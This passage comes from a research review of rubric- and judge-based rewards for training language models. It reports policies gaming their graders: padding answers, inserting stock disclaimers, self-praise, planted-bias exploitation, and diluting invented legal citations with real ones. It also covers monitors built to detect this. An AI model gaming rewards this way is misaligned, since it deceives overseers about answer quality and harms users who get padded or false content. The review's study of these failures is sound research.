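Policies can learn even less from judges that give an immediate verdict. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies on grade-school problems with judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, the policy's accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, although the judges accepted more and more of its answers. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after it, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Training on the real answers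 raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges had limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with the real answers.

The wrong answers that were accepted in Wang's runs looked much like ordinary solutions. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, which the policy gave as 31 instead of 41. Such an error is much harder to spot in a sample of accepted answers than a lone "{".

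A model can exploit its own judgment in the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 served as both policy and judge on the same kind of problem. In three of five runs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, with no significant change in how many answers were correct. The same risk may apply to systems such as DeepSeek-V4, in which the policy grades its own work, although DeepSeek-V4 reasons before it scores.

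Wang also found that a judge's initial accuracy helped predict how badly a policy would exploit it. Accuracy here means the chance that the judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which ranged from 68% to 89%. Policies fooled the more accurate judges less (the rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide margin of error). Liu and colleagues found that test scores predicted nothing, but they compared judges only a few points apart, on responses from other models. Wang's judges varied much more in accuracy, and Wang measured it on answers from the policies that were about to be trained. As with judges that hold the answer key, a judge's errors on the policy's own responses probably predict exploitation better than a small lead on a general benchmark does.

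## How does a rubric become a reward, and what does it improve?

A judge without a reference answer must infer what a good response would contain. A rubric lists this in advance for each prompt. Much of the work on rubric rewards builds on a method from Gunjal and colleagues, who used it to train Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions.

### From a reference answer to a reward

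Each question comes with a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o reads both and writes 7 to 20 criteria, averaging 7.5. Each criterion must make sense on its own, so that a reader without medical training could apply it. The model labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A pitfall is a mistake that people often make when answering the question.

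During training, the policy generates 16 responses to a question, and GPT-4o-mini judges them using the rubric. The judge's input doesn't include the reference answer, so the reference can affect the reward only through the rubric's criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge rules on each criterion separately, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With w for the weight of a criterion and k for the number of criteria, the reward is a weighted average:

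reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The weights are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.8 for Pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the question is which scan best detects a ureteric stone, a stone stuck in the tube between the kidney and the bladder. Answer A rambles, but it names the right scan and warns that pregnant patients should start with an ultrasound. Answer B names the same scan in a few clear sentences and recommends it to everyone, including pregnant patients.

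| Criterion | Label and weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan | Essential, 1.0 | Met | Met | Met |
| Explains that it detects stones of varying size and composition | Important, 0.7 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Is concise | Optional, 0.3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Avoids recommending CT as the first scan in pregnancy | Pitfall, 0.8 | Met | Not met | Not met |
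| **Reward** | | 1.8/2.8 = 0.64 | 2.0/2.8 = 0.71 | 1.3/2.8 = 0.46 |

Answer B wins despite its bad advice because a good explanation and brevity are worth 1.0 together, while avoiding the pitfall is worth only 0.8. B's win also depends on a debatable judgment. If B says only that the scan "finds almost any stone", a stricter judge may decide that this doesn't cover size and composition, which would lower B's reward to 0.46.

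GRPO then amplifies the effect of this ruling, because it divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If half of the 16 responses resemble A and half resemble B, each B response gets an advantage of +0.97 from the lenient judge, who puts B ahead by 0.07, and −0.97 from the strict one, who puts B behind by 0.18.

Longer rubrics dilute each criterion further. The medical questions average about 2.4 Essential criteria, 2.6 Important, 1.7 Optional and 1.0 Pitfall, with a combined weight of about 5.5. A typical response therefore loses about 15% of the available reward for committing the pitfall and about 18% for missing one Essential criterion. Yet the instructions for the rubric writer define an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, whereas a weighted average only lowers the reward.

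*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a veto instead. If the judge confirms a pitfall, the response loses all its credit, both for the other criteria and for a correct final answer. In the example, B would get 0, while A would get 1.0/2.0, or 0.5, because only the other three criteria count towards the average. The drawback is that a good response loses its whole reward if the judge mistakenly confirms a pitfall.

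Pitfall criteria can also fail because of their wording. Gunjal and colleagues say that pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. But their published instructions ask the rubric writer to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give it a negative weight. If a judge took such a criterion literally and the formula applied the positive weight of 0.8, the policy would earn reward for making the mistake.

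### What the training improved

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical policies on HealthBench and their science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, in which a judge grades a model's responses using criteria written by clinicians, about 48,000 in all. The researchers compared rubric rewards with direct scoring, in which the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. They report that the best rubric reward raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and the GPQA-Diamond score by up to 7%, relative to direct scoring.

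The advantage almost disappears when the judge without a rubric can see the reference answer. The paper's first version reported a 28% gain over direct scoring on HealthBench, but the best rubric reward reached 31.9% and reference-guided scoring reached 31.6%. On GPQA-Diamond the two were about a point apart, while repeated evaluations differed by roughly four points.

HealthBench can also supply rubrics for training. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on part of the benchmark and tested them on held-out conversations, which let them compare the clinicians' criteria with model-written ones.

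| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 23.9% |
| Scoring against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric clinicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points to direct scoring and a rubric alone adds 8.1, but together they add 12.0, less than the sum of the two. Their gains partly overlap because both show the judge what the response should contain. The rest of the gain comes from splitting that information into separate criteria. A policy that simply imitated the experts' answers scored only 20.4%.

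The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that models write better rubrics than clinicians, and the paper treats the two as comparable. The result suggests that a developer who can afford expert answers may not also need experts to write the criteria. Without reference answers, the choice of rubric writer made a modest difference. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%.

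Other runs tested which parts of the rubric improved the score. Full rubrics specific to each question gave 37.2%, while four generic criteria, the same for every question, gave 29.0%. Keeping only the Essential criteria gave 35.6%. Removing the weights gave 37.6% and removing the pitfalls gave 38.4%, so neither seems to have helped. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at anticipating the mistakes a policy will make.

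All of those runs used the implicit reward, in which the judge decides how to weigh the criteria. In the first version of the paper, the implicit reward outperformed the explicit average in all four comparisons, which covered two domains and two rubric writers. On GPQA-Diamond, the explicit reward with GPT-4o's rubrics left the policy at 30.3%, the same score as the untrained model. These results complicate the case that rubrics make rewards transparent, because an outsider can check the arithmetic only in the explicit reward, which trained worse policies.

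The HealthBench gains should also be discounted somewhat, because the benchmark resembles the training. Both use a language model to check responses against a list of medical criteria, so a policy that learned to satisfy such a judge would score well on the test too. GPQA-Diamond doesn't share this weakness because it has an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller.

### Checklists against reward models

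*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) compared rubrics with reward models, the standard tool of RLHF, whereas the work in medicine compared them with other ways of prompting a judge. The study used 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each one, Qwen2.5-72B was given responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and turned the list into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.

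The same model then judged two responses to each instruction. It scored each response on every checklist item from 0 to 100, repeating this 25 times to reduce noise. If code could settle an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, a program also checked it, and the item's score was the average of the model's and the program's scores. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on any single item and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation. The policy therefore trained on preference labels derived from the checklist scores, not on the scores directly.

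The comparison rewards used the same procedure. One was Skywork, a scalar reward model near the top of a public ranking. The other was the same 72-billion-parameter judge with the same 25 samples but no checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | Judge without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
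| IFEval (strict, per prompt) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 28.8 |

The comparison between the two judges is the cleanest result because only the checklist changed, and the checklist gave better results on all five benchmarks. A request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish shows why. One response was correct and another was a garbled mix of several languages. The judge gave both 100 without the checklist, but with it gave the correct response 95 and the garbled one 0.

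The comparison with the reward model, Skywork, doesn't fully support the paper's title. Checklist training was the only method that improved results on every benchmark, but Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval. In those two benchmarks, a judge decides which response is better overall, which is closer to what a reward model predicts. Checklist training did better on FollowBench, InFoBench and IFEval, which measure what a checklist rewards: how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets.

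Training with checklist scores as the reward improved instruction following more than training with Skywork's scores, even though the checklist scores were worse at predicting which response people prefer. On the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test of reward models, the checklist scores ranked the preferred response higher 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork's. On safety questions, the figures were 71.4% and 93.0%.

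In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, which apparently met enough checklist items to be rewarded. Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, and gave that requirement the maximum weight.

### Research plans, search queries and stories

Some of the best evidence for rubric rewards comes from outside medicine, where researchers have measured the results with human experts or without any judge.

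In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan research. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each published paper. A frozen copy of the policy graded the plans, counting a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The copy could judge plans it couldn't have written because it saw the criteria and the policy didn't. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the study, preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria.

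Longer plans tend to cover more criteria, and the plans grew much longer in early experiments. Goel and colleagues therefore set a strict length limit for the final plan but did not limit the model's reasoning beforehand.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), a team at the investment company Vanguard, measured success without a judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes how they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria: preserving what the question asks (weight 0.35), keeping its names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). During training, a judge scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The weighted score made up 15% to 45% of the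 reward, and the rest came from a program that checked whether the search results contained the known answer.

| Reward | Answer in the top three results | Groups whose rewards differed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the question as asked) | 71.9% | – |
| Program, right or wrong | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Program, graded | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Program, graded, plus rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 44–45% |

The right-or-wrong reward gave all eight rewrites of a question the same score in most groups, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. The graded program produced different scores within most of those groups, but the resulting rewrites found no more answers than the original questions did. Adding the rubric barely increased the share of groups with differing scores, yet it raised the success rate by about two points, so the content of the criteria must have helped beyond making the scale finer. The gain is small,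 and it comes from general-knowledge questions with known answers, not from the financial documents that motivated the work.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that people preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Their judge compares stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and they add criteria as training proceeds. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, their model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, against 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the approach Gunjal and colleagues use.

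### Do rubric rewards include verifiable rewards?

Gunjal and colleagues view RLVR as a rubric with one criterion, based on a formal remark that rubric rewards subsume RLVR. With a single criterion of weight 1, the weighted average reduces to c₁. If c₁ is 1 when the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is identical to that of RLVR.

This is true of the formula, but it is also true of rewards that no one would call verifiable. The single criterion could be "most users would like this response". The paper also allows criteria to take values between 0 and 1, so a scalar reward model rescaled to that range is also a rubric with one criterion. The formula covers both RLHF and RLVR because it specifies only how to add up verdicts. RLVR is hard to game because of how it produces the verdict, which the remark doesn't address.

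The paper calls c a "correctness function", but in its experiments c is GPT-4o-mini's opinion. Any two working programs that compare a number with 408 will return the same verdict, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. *Judging the Judges* tested the effect of replacing the judge that applies a rubric. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model five times on the same medical questions and rubrics, each time with a different judge, and did the same for science.

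The resulting policies scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, compared with 25.7% before training. The choice of judge changed the score by up to 4.3 points, more than half of the 8.2-point gain from training with the best judge. On GPQA-Diamond, which is graded against an answer key, the scores ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. The paper nevertheless repeats the subsumption claim and applies it to the implicit version, in which the judge gives only an overall rating.

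A good rubric narrows the judge's discretion and seems to help weak judges most. In another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, adding a rubric to the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter judge raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the rubric made almost no difference (24.9% and 25.0%), so the pattern isn't smooth.

The claim holds in substance as well as in form for criteria that a program can check. The programs in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists return the same verdict whoever runs them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) goes further and gives the judge a Python interpreter, so it can test mechanical constraints by running code and use its own reasoning only for questions of meaning.

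### Where preferences enter

With a rubric, preferences enter earlier than in RLHF, when someone decides what to list and how much each item should count.

| Training task | Who writes the criteria | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and science questions | A model with a reference answer, or clinicians | The researchers, one weight per label |
| Everyday instructions | A model that has read good and bad responses | The same model |
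| Research plans | One model drafts 15 from a paper and another keeps 10 | No one; all count equally |
| Search queries | The researchers, from about 100 expert gradings | The experts |

Choosing weights is a value judgment, though they can look like technical settings. In the scan example, raising the pitfall's weight from 0.8 to 1.1 would put answer A ahead, by 0.68 to 0.65. Doctors and patients should have views on whether clear writing can make up for bad advice to pregnant patients. The researchers' default weights settled this for every question in the dataset. In the implicit version, the judge decides it separately for each response, and no one can look up how it weighed the criteria.

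The source of the criteria matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics grounded in the task's own requirements, in outside knowledge such as professional standards, and in the observed behaviour of models. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the trained policy met all of FollowBench's constraints 75.3% of the time when the model writing the checklist had first read sample responses, and 72.8% when that model saw only the instruction. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* instead derives its criteria only from the instruction, to avoid bias that a rubric writer can pick up from the rubrics it learned from. Criteria based on expert judgement can be flawed too. Bansal and colleagues warn that any blind spot among the few people who graded their examples will spread to everything the policy does.

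Some systems learn their rubrics directly from preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which consists of two 8-billion-parameter models. One reads a prompt and writes a rubric. The other reads the prompt, two responses and the rubric, goes through the criteria one by one, and picks the better response. Both first learn to imitate examples, then take turns training with GRPO, with one fixed while the other trains. The rubric writer receives a reward of 1 if the judge's pick matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't. The judge receives the same reward, plus a bonus for following the required format.

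Rubric-ARM predicts preferences well, averaging 74.8% across a set of reward-model benchmarks. A similar pair of models trained only to imitate examples averaged 70.1%, and the underlying model without further training averaged 58.9%. To train a policy, the judge compares each new response with the policy's most predictable one twice, once in each order. The reward is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the new response wins neither, one or both comparisons.

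In this procedure, the writer is rewarded when its criterion leads the judge to the labelled choice, whether or not the criterion describes a good response. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" would earn reward even if the depth wasn't useful, and the rubric would turn the labellers' bias into a reasonable-sounding requirement. Xu and colleagues call the rubric a latent action, meaning an intermediate step that the system can choose freely as long as the final prediction is right. A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same target, but its intermediate steps are contained in its parameters.

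Written rubrics are still useful because a developer can read them, spot the criterion about depth and remove it, which no one can do with a number from a scalar reward model. Removing it would make the system look worse, though, because success is measured by agreement with labels that favour length.

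## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a rubric?

A response can score higher on a rubric than it deserves for two reasons. The judge may credit the response for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the judge may apply every criterion correctly but the rubric doesn't cover one of the response's faults. A better judge helps with the first problem but not the second.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was a weighted average of the judge's rulings on the rubric's criteria.

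They trained one policy per subject with each of two judges and kept the other settings the same. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, the cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues had used, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' responses with the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical rulings and 76% of science rulings, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects.

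### Credit for what isn't there

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in its subject. Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge now credited but had rejected 25 steps earlier, since these are what the policy has apparently just learned to satisfy. They call the undeserved share of this new credit the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

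Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the second criterion, and two of them reject the third. A criterion counts toward the exploitation rate only if all three reject it, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

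With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's training score kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, the panel's score rose only from 0.30 to 0.35. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the training score stayed close to the panel's score.

Results were similar on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The medical policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% and stayed near that score.

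Using a larger policy didn't prevent the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the policy. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rise in the rate may overstate how much the policies learned to exploit the judge. Once a policy stops improving, it meets few new criteria, so more of the new credit comes from an inconsistent judge changing its ruling on much the same text. This would raise the rate even if the policy had learned no new ways to exploit the judge. In science, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved at the first measurement, which suggests the judge was lenient from the start. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had stopped, which is stronger evidence of exploitation.

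The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 rulings per subject, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal importance and equals 100 for perfect agreement. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80. When gpt-oss-120b and the panel disagree, there is no strong reason to believe the panel, though its unanimity helps. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that looks undeserved under gpt-oss-120b may therefore be the panel's mistake. (The experts graded older models' responses with different rubrics, so the comparison is indirect.)

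GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science on the same measure, only a few points lower. This small difference on fixed responses became large during training, as also happened with judges that were given the answer key. But Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

### How judges misread criteria

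In 53,447 cases across the four main runs, the judges gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each error, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three groups. The published diagnoses leave out the medical and scientific content, so the examples below are invented to fit the groups' definitions.

| Error | Share | What the criterion asks for | What the judge accepts |
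|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36% | States that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood | A response that mentions the increase but not the dilution |
| Something implied counts as stated | 35% | Recommends seeing a doctor and explains why | "You should see a doctor", with no reason |
| A related point counts as the exact one | 29% | States that the drug raises the risk of bleeding | A response that says the drug has side effects |

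The grading instructions told the judges to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so the first kind of error was a failure to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect a basic limit of rubric grading. They may instead reflect how people and models write rubrics, since both judges read the same criteria. A rubric writer could split many of the compound criteria into separate items.

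The credited responses are relevant but don't quite say what the criterion requires, and a busy person checking a sample would probably pass many of them too.

### Why policies find some biases sooner

A real judge has many weaknesses, so it's hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the response with the rubric. The other checks for a single irrelevant feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. The researchers can then track the rubric score separately from the bonus, which a developer with a biased judge can't do.

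The bonus rewarded one of four features: particular words, a three-part layout, a blessing or reassuring phrase, or praise for the response itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instructions called VerInstruct, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score fell or levelled off. The other two combinations, blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produces those features on those tasks and might have found them with more training.

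They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus added about 0.1 to the average reward and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the top-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with that share set between 15% and 30%, and used the step that came up most often.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
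|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing or reassurance | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good responses, those that score above 0.5 on the rubric, with how common it is in poor ones. If self-praise appears in 10% of good responses and 18% of poor ones, the ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.18/0.82), or about 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

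Policies generally found features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues explain that when a feature often accompanies good work, training reinforces both, so the feature becomes more common. Self-praise accompanied poor responses, so the rubric score discouraged it, and the bonus took hundreds of steps to overcome this.

The odds ratio complements Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, which depends partly on how often a policy produces a trick. The ratio helps explain why a trick becomes more or less frequent before anyone would call it an exploit. The CHERRL results cover only six cases, so they can't separate the ratio's effect from that of the feature's initial frequency.

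Once hacking began, the rewarded feature usually spread quickly, becoming at least 40% more common within 100 steps. Only the three-part layout on VerInstruct spread more slowly. When simply asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus made policies find a bias sooner but didn't make the layout spread faster. As policies improve, they will presumably find such a layout easier to write, so difficulty may protect a judge less.

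Self-praise was the last feature to take hold and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the self-praising policy scored 36.1, against 47.4 for a policy trained on the rubric alone and 42.8 for the original model. On IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, the corresponding scores were 23.7, 33.3 and 31.7. The problem could have gone unnoticed on a general chat benchmark, since the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

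Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, writes code to count it, and narrows down the step at which it began. Across the six runs with hacking, the better version of the agent missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the three-part layout, which spread so gradually that the different thresholds put its start anywhere from step 301 to 443.

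Two simpler monitors read samples from 16 points in training, one point at a time, and failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. A response that ends with a kind wish looks harmless on its own, but the pattern is suspicious if almost every response ends that way and few did 200 steps earlier. The agent's task was still easier than a developer's would be, because each log contained one planted bias with a fixed bonus. All six logs also contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

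### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three expensive models on every checkpoint is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put a question's rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses. They then measure how probable the policy finds the same text with and without the rubric in the prompt:

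gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because text written to satisfy a rubric is less predictable without the rubric. A gap of −0.2 means a typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric, since e^(−0.2) is about 0.82. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text from the question alone as it would if it had seen the rubric.

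In each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Someone watching only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have had no reason to stop training, because those scores peaked at or just before the final checkpoint.

In medicine, across the three policy sizes, stopping training when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score. Stopping at GPT-4o-mini's highest score would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap was the better signal for when to stop, but using it made little difference in these runs because the panel's scores fell so little after their peak.

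In a check on the method, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when its prompt included the rubrics. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini never scored much above 0.38 without the rubrics. The original model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so the training must largely have taught it to predict what they would contain.

This also means the gap measures only whether a policy writes as if it had the rubric, not whether following the rubric makes a good answer. Under gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end of training in both subjects, yet the answers were worse by another measure.

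### Better rubric scores, worse answers

That measure compared answers from the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b with the original model's answers on 500 medical questions. The same three panel models judged each pair twice. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. A weak judge can't explain the contradiction, because the same strong models made both judgments.

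The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 in several respects.

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the rubrics suggest an explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because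 a stock sentence can satisfy them. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way the answer could mislead readers or waste their time. Gunjal and colleagues ran into the same problem when their pitfall criteria failed to improve training.

The drop in correctness could reflect longer answers rather than a higher error rate, because the judges' instructions tied that rating to the number of false claims. One or two errors earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and gets a 5, while an answer with 40 claims has four errors and gets a 3.

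Something like this seems to have happened. When the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads twice as many false claims is still worse off, even if the proportion is the same.

The judges without rubrics also used criteria, including conciseness and relevance, which directly penalise padding. Their instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. This rule is sensible, but it favours the original model's style, and the study has no human preferences to compare with the judges' verdicts.

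The result was weaker on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the study's own questions, and the judges without rubrics preferred the original model in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. The ratings probably fell less because of something about the questions themselves. The paper points out that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, but this can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges never saw them.

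A better training judge reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is correlational. They didn't test it directly by retraining a policy on rebalanced rubrics. Their only length limit was a cap of 2,000 tokens. Goel and colleagues set a strict length limit, which may help explain why experts preferred their trained model's research plans.

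Rubric training doesn't always end this way. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite search queries, then had two judges from different model families rate the answers the new queries produced. The judges saw the correct answer but not the training rubric, and their ratings still showed the gain from rubric training. However, a program supplied most of the reward, and a search query offers little room for padding.

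A single criterion can also be incomplete. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an extra reward based on the proportion of a response's legal citations that are genuine. The policy learned to dilute its false citations by adding real ones. For example, if a response cites two real statutes and two invented ones, adding 12 more real statutes raises the proportion from 50% to 87.5% without removing either invention. During training, the average for this reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal task only rose from 0.667 to 0.669.

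### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A rubric can also reward something false. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. For each task, they wrote a certificate that lists what an honest answer must do and which claims the evidence rules out.

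They compared rubric-writing models on 150 of the tasks. In each test, a model reads the question and the evidence, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads that rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. A smaller Claude model then uses the rubric to score the attacker's answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a separate check by Claude Opus 5 finds that the attacker's answer breaks the certificate.

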